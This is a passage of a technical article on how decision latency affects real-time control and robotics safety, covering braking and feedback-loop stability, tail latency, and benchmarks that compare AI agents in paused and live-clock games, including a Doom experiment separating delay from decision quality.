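# Evaluating the timing of AI decisions in real-time control and robotics safety

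## How delay changes the effect of a decision

Real-time control is the use of a computer to operate a physical process while the process is running. In automated cars, robot arms and factory machines, sensors measure what is happening, a program selects an action, and brakes, motors or valves carry it out, often many times a second. Control engineers have studied the timing of these loops for decades. Using neural networks to select the actions adds a new difficulty, because a large network can take much longer than a simple controller to produce an answer, and the time it takes varies.

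An action in a real-time control system can fail because it was the wrong action or because it was the right one taken too late. A policy is the rule or trained model that turns observations into actions. Its decision quality is how good those actions are when all the policies being compared face the same delays. Whether an evaluator can measure decision quality separately from delay depends on where the delay arises and how it affects the machine.

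### From sensor to actuator

Suppose a car's camera records a pedestrian stepping into the road. The camera takes time to expose the image and pass it on, and a cable or network takes time to carry it to a computer. The policy then computes its answer, a step known as inference. The answer may sit in a queue until the control software next accepts commands. The brakes then take time to build up pressure.

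Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's answer. Action age is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect, so it includes the response latency and any further wait. The distinction comes from *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that play games. Action age is the measure that matters for safety, because the result depends on what is on the road when the action takes effect.

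A faster model does not always lower the action age. *SmoothRL* (2026) is a training method for robots that compute their next movements while still carrying out the last ones. Its software sets an upper limit on inference time and switches to the new movements only when that limit is reached. This fixed schedule makes the motion smooth, but when the model finishes early, the robot acts on an older observation than necessary.

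Parts of the control path outside the model can add a large delay. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) put motion sensors on the steering wheels of a remotely driven car and its control station, and a light in front of the car's camera. With the car standing still, the combined delay for video to reach the operator and steering to reach the car averaged about 500 ms, excluding the operator's thinking time. The mobile network accounted for only about 25 ms of this. The camera took roughly 120 ms and the steering actuation roughly 270 ms, but the team calculated both figures by subtracting the parts they could measure from the total, so errors in the other measurements affect them.

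*Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a feasibility study of running driving models in remote data centres, allows 5 ms for sensing and 3 ms for actuation within a control budget of 100 ms. The 3 ms figure covers the final checks and the issuing of a command on the car's internal network, whereas the 270 ms actuation figure runs until the steering wheel has physically begun to turn, so the two do not really conflict. A published delay is hard to use unless the reader knows which two events it lies between.

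While a decision is pending, the car usually follows the held action, the earlier command that stays in force until a new one replaces it. Designers can also specify a default action, which the system takes if no decision has arrived by the deadline. The deadline is the moment after which a decision can no longer have its intended effect. Delay also varies from one decision to the next. Engineers call this variation jitter and the rare long delays tail latency. They usually state tail latency as a high percentile, such as the 99th percentile, or p99, which is the delay that 99% of decisions do not exceed.

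### A braking example

A car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 13.8 m to stop once braking begins. An obstacle is 20 m ahead at the moment of observation, and the policy decides to brake fully. Only the action age changes between the rows below.

| Action age | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | stops after 16.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s |
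| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | hits the obstacle at 10.4 m/s |
| 1.44 s or more | 20 m | hits the obstacle at 13.9 m/s, unbraked |

The deadline for a full stop is about 0.45 s, the time the car takes to cover the spare 6.2 m at 13.9 m/s. The held action uses up this distance because it keeps the car at the same speed until the brakes engage. A test that compared only the chosen actions would give all four rows the same score.

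In this example, delay can simply be added on top of the decision, but the driver of the car with the longer delay could have chosen differently a few seconds earlier. With an action age of 1.0 s and the same brakes, a car can stop within 20 m if it approaches at about 40 km/h or less. A policy that accounts for its own delay would therefore drive more slowly, and the best policy at 0.2 s is a bad one at 1.0 s. This is why decision quality has to be defined with the delays held equal, and a ranking of policies at one delay may not hold at another.

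### Delay inside a feedback loop

Delay can also cause harm when no single decision misses a deadline. This can happen in a closed loop, where each action changes what the system observes next. For example, when a car drifts left, a lane-keeping controller steers right. By the time the correction takes effect, the car may already be back in the centre, and the correction pushes it out to the other side. The next correction is delayed in the same way. With enough delay, the swings grow in a loop that would otherwise be stable.

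Control theory puts a number on how much delay is enough. A disturbance travels round the loop, through controller and machine, and comes back as a correction. At the crossover frequency it comes back exactly as large as it set out. The phase margin is how much further the correction could lag at that frequency before it arrived in step with the disturbance and reinforced it. A pure delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω, so the additional delay that leads to instability, the delay margin, is as the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives it:

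delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency (in radians per second)

A control loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.047 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s tolerates about 0.105 s of extra delay. That is a sixth of the 0.63 s period of an oscillation at that frequency, just as 60 degrees is a sixth of a circle. If an engineer makes the controller more responsive by raising the crossover to 20 rad/s with the same phase margin, the tolerance falls to 0.052 s, so faster controllers are more sensitive to delay.

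If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the smallest resulting margin counts. *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025), on electricity grids, points out that delay never makes a loop without a crossover unstable, although it still changes how quickly the loop's swings die out. The effect of delay also depends on which signal is late. In robot controllers, *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers* (2015) found the phase margin more sensitive to delay in the damping feedback, which resists motion, than in the stiffness feedback, which pulls the joint back into position. The phase margin was far lower when the damping feedback was 15 ms late than when it was 1 ms late.

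*Adaptive Control* recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, the interval between two control updates. A controller that updates every 20 ms and just meets this standard may withstand only 20 ms of unplanned delay. The formula for delay margin assumes a linear system and a constant delay. A neural-network policy on a real vehicle meets neither assumption, so evaluators mostly have to find how much delay it can tolerate by adding delay and observing how the vehicle behaves.

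### Hard deadlines and gradual loss

A deadline is hard if any late result counts as a failure, as when a vehicle must stop short of an obstacle. Loss is gradual if the outcome gets somewhat worse with each further delay, as when a car wanders more and more within its lane. The same event can fit either description, depending on the measure. In the braking example, the collision rate jumps from zero to one at 0.45 s, while the impact speed climbs from zero, very steeply at first, reaching 3.2 m/s at 0.05 s past the deadline.

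*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the effects of adding artificial delay to driving models. With delays of up to 100 ms, the models completed 92–100% of their routes and collided in 0–25% of cases. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, the models completed at most about 8% of routes and collided in 83–100% of cases. The paper calls this a cliff. Either a series of missed braking deadlines or a steering loop pushed past its delay margin would produce it, and these results alone are not enough to distinguish between them. The percentages look like fractions of twelve, so each may be based on few runs.

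Missing one deadline in a control loop is often harmless. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes the ordinary case, in which the actuator reapplies the old command from its buffer and the machine keeps running. If misses are too frequent or too many occur in a row, the system can become unstable. Lengthening the control period until no deadline is missed is not obviously better, because it delays every correction. According to the same text, permitting some misses can improve control.

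Designers choose how a control system responds when a computation misses its deadline. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) separates this choice into two parts. The software can stop the late computation or let it run into the next period, and the actuator can hold the previous command or drop to zero. The safer option depends on the machine. Zero torque may suit a wheeled robot on a flat floor but would let a raised arm fall. Two systems with the same policy and the same delays can therefore differ in safety because they handle missed deadlines differently.

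### Average and worst-case delay

The average delay is a poor guide to whether a system will meet a hard deadline. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports the delay from the publication of sensor data to the driving decision for the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe on a full-size vehicle. The mean was 522 ms, the 95th percentile 789 ms, the 99th percentile 1,037 ms and the maximum 1,418 ms. If these delays are used as action ages in the braking example, the impact speed is 3.8 m/s at the mean and 10.7 m/s at the 99th percentile. The true action ages would be longer because the measurement leaves out sensor capture and actuation.

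These figures come from one vehicle and have no confidence intervals. The tail values need some caution because the paper lists a 99th percentile for the perception stage that is higher than the maximum, which is impossible. The mean of 522 ms is more reliable. About 369 ms of it went into passing messages between programs on the same computer, and a faster neural network would not have reduced that time.

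According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), deep-learning software and graphics processors are designed for good average speed, and the processors reduce the average response time but make individual delays highly variable. This is one reason decision times have long tails. Even a fast system can have a pronounced tail. The small game-playing model that Shin, Lee and colleagues trained in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders* (2026) had a median decision time of 2.14 ms and a 90th percentile of 15.94 ms, more than seven times as long. *COLA* (2023) identifies tail latency as the key timing factor in driving safety for automated vehicles.

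*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark for vehicle computers, measures delay at the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks. Its designers chose that level partly because higher percentiles need more samples, and they wanted a run to take about a day rather than weeks. At ten decisions a second, the one in a thousand that is slower than this percentile still occurs about every 100 seconds. *FALCON* (2026), which presents a perception system for cars, argues that a safety case needs to check the worst-case execution time, a limit that holds for every camera frame, against the deadline. That limit is hard to establish by measurement alone. On a common embedded processor, the worst case that the *FALCON* team observed kept rising the longer they watched. They also found that perception models differ about 25-fold in how much their computing time varies, and that this variation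 is independent of accuracy.

### Paused tests and real-time learning

A paused evaluation stops the environment while the model computes, whereas a live-clock evaluation lets it keep changing. Pausing is convenient and makes results easy to repeat. It also matches the Markov decision process (MDP), the mathematical framework behind most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a policy learns from rewards. In an MDP, the policy selects an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The framework assumes that the environment doesn't change between the observation of a state and the action taken in it, which suits chess better than driving, where the car keeps moving while the policy computes.

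Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of delay in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* by reordering the steps of a standard learning algorithm. The standard version observes, chooses an action, updates what it has learned, and only then acts. They moved the update to after the action. In a turn-based environment, the two versions learn the same policy in the same way. In the experiment, a robot arm descended towards an egg while a person pressed a button to stop it, with 50 ms added to simulate a longer learning step. The standard version failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop. Only four people took part, for 80 attempts per version, but the size of the gap and the simplicity of the task make another explanation unlikely.

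In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) replace the turn-based formulation with a formal framework in which the environment moves on under the action chosen one step earlier while the policy computes the next. They also prove that this real-time process is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose state includes the pending action, which is an MDP with a delay of one step. The MDP formalism can therefore describe a moving world if the delay is included, but the usual practice leaves it out. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, did worse in the real-time versions of their test tasks than in the turn-based ones. However, the framework gives the policy exactly one step to answer, so it cannot represent jitter.

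Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, allow inference times to vary and add a default behaviour for steps at which no action is ready. They split the regret, meaning the reward lost against an ideal policy that acts at every step, into three terms:

total regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

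Inaction loss comes from following the default behaviour between decisions. Running several copies of the model with staggered starts can remove it, because some copy then has an answer ready at each step. Delay loss comes from acting on an old state, and extra copies do not reduce it. Its worst-case lower bound grows with 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of steps that pass during inference and p measures how predictable the environment is. If p is 0.9, the expression is 0.10 for one step and 0.41 for five. If the environment is fully predictable, p is 1 and the expression is zero, because the old state already determines the present one. The same 200 ms delay can therefore cause almost no loss on an empty test track and a large loss among pedestrians. These bounds apply to worst-case environments and do not measure the loss of any particular system.

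The split also assumes that designers can vary inference time by itself. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) shows why they often cannot. In a plain network of N layers, each taking time δ, the action is based on an observation that is Nδ old. Removing layers makes the observation fresher but limits what the network can compute from it. The team recovered part of the lost performance by adding shortcuts that carry recent observations past some of the layers. In many of their test environments, performance came close to that of a policy with no delay, as long as each layer was quick. Without such measures, a larger model tends to make better choices but from older observations, and its live-clock score combines both effects.

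## Language-model agents in games that pause and games that keep running

The simplest way to look for the effect of delay is to run the same tasks twice, once with the clock paused while the model decides and once with it running. Video games suit this comparison because a program can freeze them and a lost game harms nobody. In most game benchmarks for language models, the game advances only after the model has answered. VideoGameBench, a 2025 test in which vision-language models play ten popular video games, runs both live and paused. However, Pan and colleagues class its paused comparison as partial and note that it does not vary the speed of the games. Their own benchmark, RealtimeBench, offers a full paused comparison and varies game speed.

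### Six games and four clocks

In RealtimeBench, models play six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (an obstacle run), River (a shooting game) and Bird (in which a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes). Each game has 30 tasks, for a total of 180. A task fixes the level or random seed, the difficulty and the permitted length of play. Ten of each game's tasks are used for testing, and the other twenty for developing and selecting improvements.

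The models receive text, not images. A program called the harness sits between the model and the game, describes the current positions, hazards and timing, and lists the legal actions. It is allowed to calculate distances from the current state but not to look ahead. The action held while the model computes may keep Mario running towards an enemy.

Each game has a target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 25 pipes in Bird, and the score measures progress towards it:

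score = 100 × min(peak progress / target, 1)

The formula uses peak progress, so a model that crashes loses only the progress it would have made afterwards. This penalty is lenient, and a score for a real vehicle would have to treat collisions differently.

Pan and colleagues ran the test tasks at four clock settings: paused, live, 1.5 times live speed and twice live speed. Each game has its own live speed. At live speed, the snake makes 1.5 moves a second, so one move, or tick, lasts 667 ms.

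In one recorded game of Snake, a late response made a safe turn fatal. At tick 201, the model chose a safe left turn, but its response took 824 ms. By then the tick had ended and the held action had moved the snake one square further down. The left turn now led into a deadly decoy, which the snake hit at tick 203. If the observation came at the start of tick 201, the action age was about 1.33 s, half a second more than the response latency, because the snake can only turn on a tick. Late braking in the braking example still reduced the impact speed, whereas the late turn in Snake caused the collision.

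### The ranking reverses when the clock runs

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. A decision model assigns probabilities to a list of given options and writes no text. GPT-6.1-sol's mean latency was 18.97 s per response at medium reasoning effort, and Jev's was 0.52 s.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live | Jev, 1.5× | Jev, 2× |
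|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 | 19.12 | 17.40 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 | 19.92 | 4.87 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 | 5.94 | 5.07 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 | 10.15 | 6.17 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 | 7.73 | 4.53 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

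GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in every game except River when the games were paused, but lost to Jev in all six when they kept running, averaging 1.51 against 13.51. This is unsurprising given its response times. Its median response took 14 s in Snake, during which the snake makes 21 moves, and 31 s in Tetris, long enough for a piece to fall between 69 and 155 rows, depending on the level. Each game ran on the held action for most of its duration.

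Jev also lost about half its average score when the games no longer paused for its answers, even though it was much faster. In Snake, its median response took 0.33 s and 95% of its responses arrived within 0.44 s, well inside a tick, yet its score fell from 39.65 to 14.98. An answer that arrives within the tick can still take effect one move after the observation, and a single late turn can end the game. The published averages do not show which of these lowered the score more.

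Speed alone did not produce good play either. All ten decision models that Pan and colleagues tested had mean latencies below one second, but their average scores on the live clock ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. StartLux 27B had the highest score of any model, including the language models, but was the second slowest of the ten decision models at 0.82 s. The fastest, JevK5 4B, answered in 0.25 s and scored 7.42. Two language models that their makers promote for fast inference, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, scored 5.95 and 2.44.

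### Instructions from a slow teacher

GPT-6.1-sol's reasoning can still help if it takes place before the game. In a method called Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher and Jev as its student. Each round has four steps:

1. Jev plays a game's ten feedback tasks on the live clock, and the software records its observations, actions, response latencies and action ages.
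2. The teacher studies the failures, returns to saved moments in those games with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other actions.
3. The teacher writes draft instructions, Jev tries them at its own live speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays the ten validation tasks with the new instructions, which replace the old ones only if the mean score is higher.

Jev then plays the test tasks without calling the teacher. Two rounds raised its average score from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Some of the instructions are general tactics, such as keeping an escape route open in Snake. Others deal directly with delay, such as allowing for action age when timing a jump in Mario. The model did not change and its delay stayed roughly the same, so the gain came from better decisions. Pan and colleagues give no paused scores for Jev with the new instructions, so it is unknown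 how much of the gain would remain with the clock stopped.

The teacher's practice and the student's practice both seem to matter. After one round, instructions based on failures alone gave a test average of 13.08, slightly below the starting score. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The amount of practice differed between these versions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that corrections worked out in a paused game need checking at live speed.

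The instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05, mostly because its Temple score jumped from 2.04 to 64.51. Its median response in Temple took only 0.08 s, so slow inference can't explain the low original score. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in Tetris and Temple. All of these tests used the games the teacher had written the instructions for. The method also needs situations that the teacher can save and replay, which isn't possible when a physical robot has just dropped something.

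### Three other ways to count thinking time

Wall-clock time includes everything that slows a model down, but a live run is hard to repeat exactly. Other researchers have replaced the wall clock with more stable measures, each of which leaves out some source of delay.

**A fixed delay for each model.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, draw on 85,305 separate questions and 138 closed-loop environments to compare 30 models. Most agent benchmarks stop the world while the model decides. In Atari games, Doom, driving and quadrotor flight, their real-time mode instead advances the world by a set number of steps per decision, with the previous action held:

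steps advanced = round(median latency of the model / length of one step)

The team measures each model's median latency once, rounds it to the nearest 10 ms and uses it as the delay for every decision, so that episodes are reproducible. Rounding that delay to the nearest whole step can also matter. If a step lasts 100 ms, the world does not advance while a model with a median of 40 ms decides, so that model in effect plays a paused game. The world advances one step for a model with a median of either 60 ms or 140 ms.

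A median also doesn't show how slow the slower half of the responses are. In Mario, Pan and colleagues recorded a median latency of 0.88 s for MiMo and a 95th percentile of 13.64 s. In Snake, a preview decision model served by Alibaba Cloud had a median of 0.53 s, which fits inside a tick, and a 95th percentile of 6.54 s, which is almost ten ticks. A test that assumed a latency of 0.53 s for every decision would leave out the roughly one in twenty answers that take almost ten ticks or longer.

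With a constant delay, the model's response time also no longer depends on the situation. A reasoning model may well take longest on the hardest positions, and if those are also the most urgent, a constant delay makes the model look safer than it is. The problem should be smaller for models like Jev, which compute their answer in a single pass.

The results show that accuracy on isolated decisions is a poor guide to closed-loop performance. Jev, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly on 67.8% of single agent steps, but their closed-loop success rates were 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7%, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong action changes every later observation. The closed-loop rates are averages over 127 environments, many of which wait for the model, so they don't show how much real-time mode lowered each model's performance.

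*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that a language model generates. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a scripted partner. The game advances one step after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the time pressure. If the model has not produced a valid action by then, the game applies a default action, which keeps the player moving in the same direction or, in the cooking game, leaves it idle.

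Counting tokens makes the results independent of hardware and network traffic, so another laboratory can reproduce them. The method assumes that computing time is proportional to the number of tokens. In the team's own runs, computing time rose by 0.047 s per token in an almost perfectly straight line. Unlike a fixed median, a token count assigns a longer delay to longer reasoning. It leaves out queues, network delays and differences in speed between models. The team warns against using it to compare different model families, partly because those families divide text into tokens differently.

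The team used this clock to compare a reactive agent, which answers within every step, with a planning agent, which may reason across many steps. Scores run from 0 to 1. As the games became harder, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15. As the time per step shrank from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. A third agent, AgileThinker, runs both processes in parallel. Its planner reasons continuously, and near the end of each step its reactive process reads the unfinished reasoning and the latest observation, then chooses an action. Its score fell only to 0.50 with harder games and 0.58 with less time per step. Running two models at once takes more computing power, which a clock based on elapsed tokens does not measure.

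AgileThinker kept its advantage when the team repeated the test in wall-clock time. However, each step in that test lasted six minutes, to match about 8,000 tokens. The experiment therefore offers some evidence on how to divide time between planning and reacting, but little on whether such an agent could control a machine that needs several commands a second.

**Fitting the model to a latency target.** In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat latency as something a designer can choose. Their software, FPX, selects a model size, then stores some layers in 4-bit numbers and the rest in 8-bit. Numbers with fewer bits make computation faster but less exact, so FPX uses 4 bits for the layers least affected by the lost precision. By changing the mix, it can approach any latency target within its range.

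They tested it in Street Fighter, where the fight continues while the model computes, and in a trading simulation, where all agents see the same historical market data and a simulated exchange gives better prices to those that respond sooner. This price advantage shrinks linearly with delay. The researchers therefore chose the penalty for delay in trading, whereas in Street Fighter it depends on what the opponent does in the meantime.

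The best balance of speed and decision quality differed between the two settings. In Street Fighter, small models did well as long as they answered quickly, and agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. In trading, small models often misread the market and lost the benefit of their speed. In both settings, performance rose as latency fell, then dropped once the model became too inaccurate. Kang and colleagues report improvements of up to 80% in win rate and up to 26.52% in daily yield. Compression changes the model's choices as well as their timing, so these gains combine the effects of speed and decision quality.

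### Whether the drop measures the cost of delay

In RealtimeBench, GPT-6.1-sol scores 42 points lower out of 100 when the game keeps running than when it pauses, and Jev scores 15 points lower. Each model has the same tasks and legal actions in both conditions, so letting the game run during inference must cause most of the drop. The size of the drop is much harder to interpret, and it is not a simple measure of the effect of delay.

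How far a model's score drops when a game keeps running instead of pausing depends first on the game's speed. Pan and colleagues set the pace of each game, and Temple runs at only 0.30 to 0.70 times its original speed. At one move every minute, GPT-6.1-sol would have had time for nearly every answer in Snake, and its score should have been close to the paused one. The drop is therefore a result for a particular model at a particular pace. Running the games at 1.5 and 2 times live speed shows how quickly performance falls as the pace rises.

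Measured latency also depends on the equipment. The team ran the smaller models on its own graphics processors and reached others, including GPT-6.1-sol, over the internet. Latency for the models reached over the internet includes network time and any delay caused by the provider's load that day. Latency also depends on settings, and reducing a model's reasoning can raise or lower its score. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested two GPT models on streams of changing information. Switching reasoning off raised Terra's time-sensitive score from 52.1% to 55.5% and lowered Luna's from 45.5% to 30.9%.

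Many of the live scores are also at or near the lowest the test can give. GPT-6.1-sol's 0.12 in Snake equals one piece of food in ten games, and it scored the same at 1.5 and 2 times live speed. Four other models also scored 0.12 on the live clock, with mean latencies between 0.40 s and 7.72 s. Once a model scores this low, further delay cannot lower its score. A model with a higher paused score can also lose more points, so the drops of 42 and 15 points do not mean that delay harmed GPT-6.1-sol about three times as much.

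With only ten test tasks per game, chance can affect the scores considerably. With its original instructions, Jev scored 20.35 on the ten validation tasks in River and 8.63 on the ten test tasks. In Temple, it scored 3.65 on the validation tasks and 10.86 on the test tasks. If the choice of tasks can move a score by 7 to 12 points, GPT-6.1-sol's 3-point lead in paused Snake and Jev's 4-point lead in River mean little. The claim that GPT-6.1-sol wins five of six paused games is therefore weakly supported. The reversal in the averages is much better supported, because GPT-6.1-sol's live scores are close to zero in nearly every game.

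The text observations make the test easier than controlling a machine with a camera, because they remove image-processing time and vision errors. Including perception would probably lower both the paused and the live scores, but its effect on the difference between them is hard to predict.

Even a perfect measurement of the drop would combine several effects. GPT-6.1-sol can respond to each new situation in the paused game, but in the live game it makes far fewer decisions and bases each on an old observation. Riemer and colleagues distinguish the resulting losses as inaction and delay. The model's choices may also be badly suited to its delay, because it received the same instructions in both conditions. A model that expects to wait 14 s before it can turn again should play Snake differently from one that can turn at every tick. Under the definition of decision quality used for the braking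 example, any loss from such badly suited choices belongs to the quality component.

A cleaner split is possible when the model's decisions do not affect what it sees next. Lin and Wang recorded each model's answers to streams such as a customer-service call or the sensor readings at an assembly station, and then replayed the answers at different speeds. At every moment, their software checks whether the decision in force was right for the state the model had seen and whether that state was still current. This assigns each error to judgement, latency or both. If judgement errors are unrelated to timing, then approximately:

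share of time correct = share for a perfect model with the same delays × accuracy when time is ignored

Suppose a two-minute stream has 24 periods, each with a different correct decision. A model that always decides correctly but 1 s late is wrong for 24 of the 120 seconds, so it is right 80% of the time. A model with the same delay and 90% accuracy is right about 72% of the time.

In these tests, OpenAI's Astra at low reasoning effort was right 99.9% of the time when latency did not count and 49.5% when it did, averaged over update intervals from 0.5 to 8 s. Jev scored 62.4% and 58.5%, respectively. Almost all of Astra's errors came from delay, while most of Jev's were wrong judgements.

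The replay works because what the customer says doesn't depend on the model's decisions. In Snake, one late turn changes every later observation, so the recorded answers soon refer to positions that never occur. A closed-loop test therefore needs a new run with matched delays. Shin and colleagues did this in Doom by converting decision time into game ticks and giving a slow teacher the same latency as its student.

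### The case for and against pausing

Paused tests are repeatable because network traffic and server load cannot change what happens in the game. Wen and colleagues counted tokens and Chen and colleagues used fixed delays because they also wanted repeatable results. A live score for a model on a provider's servers may be impossible to reproduce a year later if the provider has changed its hardware or withdrawn the model.

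A paused score also estimates how well the same model could do on much faster hardware, which is useful for deciding whether to pay for more speed. Jev's paused average of 28.3 suggests that faster hardware alone would leave it far short of the targets, while GPT-6.1-sol has more to gain. But in Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response would have to become 21 times faster to fit into a tick, and its 95th percentile 52 times faster. According to Kang and colleagues, using 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones makes a model up to twice as fast, and 4-bit numbers make it up to four times as fast but often severely reduce its quality.

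Paused tests can lead developers to choose the wrong system. A developer who looked only at the paused averages would choose GPT-6.1-sol over Jev for a task in which GPT-6.1-sol barely functions. Longer reasoning carries no penalty in a paused test, so developers can raise a model's score by making it slower whenever this makes it more accurate. Paused tests also never use the held action or the default action, although these determine what a real machine does whenever an answer is late.

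A paused test can still rule a model out, because a model that steers into obstacles when it has unlimited time is unlikely to become safe with less. Passing the test is evidence of what the model can work out, but showing that a machine is safe requires results at that machine's speed and with its delays.

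## Separating delay from decision quality in a Doom experiment

Separating delay from decision quality in a closed loop requires a new run with matched delays. Shin and colleagues did this in the shooting game Doom for an October 2026 preprint. They gave a good player the delays of a worse one and measured how much of the gap between them this closed.

### A teacher that waits for its student

The experiment uses ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, in a mode where the game keeps running while the player decides. The game advances 35 ticks a second, so each tick lasts 28.6 ms. In the main scene, enemies approach from all sides and the player has limited ammunition. The score is hit accuracy, the share of shots that hit.

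The team counts a tick as skipped if the previous action continues through it without a new decision. If that action is a turn, holding it can carry the player's aim past the enemy. When the team made the learned model hold each action for two extra ticks, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 28.3%.

Three players take part:

- T0 is the teacher, a hand-written script that reads the exact positions of the enemies and acts without waiting.
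- S is the same script, but it sends a request to the learned model's server and waits for the reply before deciding. Its choices are still the script's own.
- D is the learned model, a neural network with about 266,000 parameters that the team trained to imitate the teacher. It reads a sentence describing the situation and picks one of seven actions.

The gap between teacher and model then splits into two parts:

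T0 − D = (T0 − S) + (S − D)

This equation holds for any three numbers because S cancels out. It is informative only because of what each bracket compares. The decision rules are the same in T0 and S, so their difference is the time component, the loss from waiting. Both S and D involve waiting for the same server, so their difference is the quality component, the loss that remains when delays match.

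T0 hit 95.5% of its shots, S 86.8% and D 80.0%. Of the 15.5-point gap between teacher and model, delay accounts for 8.7 points and decision quality for 6.8. The 95% intervals are 6.6 to 10.9 points for delay and 4.5 to 8.8 for quality, so the experiment can't establish which is larger. After three of the five pairs of runs, delay had seemed to account for about three quarters of the gap, but the last two pairs reversed that reading. The split also depends on the score used. In hits per game, quality accounted for more of the gap, at 3.3 hits against 2.5 for delay. A repeat on 56 different games gave 6.5 points for delay and 6.3 for quality, which is consistent with the two being about equal on that computer.

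The quality component could also reflect information that the model never received, since the teacher reads coordinates and the model reads a sentence. The team checked this with a version of the teacher that decides from the same sentence. Its accuracy was 1.3 points higher than S's, which could be chance, but it killed about three fewer enemies per game because it doesn't fire its last few bullets. At least for hit accuracy, most of the quality component seems to come from the model's choices.

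### The effect of the host computer

All these results come from one Windows desktop. The team then reran the 56 games on a Linux workstation with the same model and procedure.

| | Windows computer | Linux computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks skipped by S | 8.5% | under 0.1% |
| Ticks skipped by D | 7.3% | under 0.1% |
| Hit accuracy of D | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Time component | 6.5 points | −0.1 points |
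| Quality component | 6.3 points | 5.6 points |

On the Linux computer, the time component disappeared and the quality component stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that the method separates two real effects, because a change that should affect only timing changed only the time component. The time component therefore depends on both the model and the computer, so a figure for a model's delay means little without the machine it ran on.

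The model's speed explains only part of the difference. Its median decision time per game was 1.8 to 2.3 ms on the Linux computer and 2.4 to 21.2 ms on the Windows computer, all less than a tick. The operating system also controls when each program runs, but Shin and colleagues did not find out why the share of skipped ticks varied so much on the Windows machine. In earlier trial runs there, even T0, which waits for no server, skipped 6.3% to 15.3% of ticks. Moving the model to the steadier Linux computer raised its accuracy by 7 points, more than retraining gained in any of the team's comparisons with the original model.

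Running several tests at once can also change the result. To save time, the team tried three copies of S side by side on the Windows computer, each with its own server and processor cores. The copies skipped about 83% of ticks and hit only 53% to 58% of their shots, while the same script hits about 87% when it runs alone. An evaluator who had tested only a learned model this way might have blamed the model for the missed shots.

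Load on the host computer can also affect driving simulators. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated scripted scenes 1,000 times in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, while other programs put load on the processors. In the worst case, one vehicle's position varied between runs with a standard deviation of 59 cm. The standard deviation stayed below 1 cm when the load was 75% or less and everything after a collision was excluded. Giving the simulator priority over the other programs reduced the variation at high load but did not remove it. CARLA advanced in fixed steps in these tests, so host load can affect a simulator even if it waits for its controller. These figures come from an old version of CARLA on one machine, and Chance and colleagues recommend that users measure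 the variation on their own machines.

### Why counting whole ticks hid the loss

*System1-Arena* avoids the host's timing by turning each model's latency into a whole number of steps. Shin and colleagues call this shortcut tick conversion. Their version rounds down:

ticks held = whole part of (decision time / 28.6 ms)

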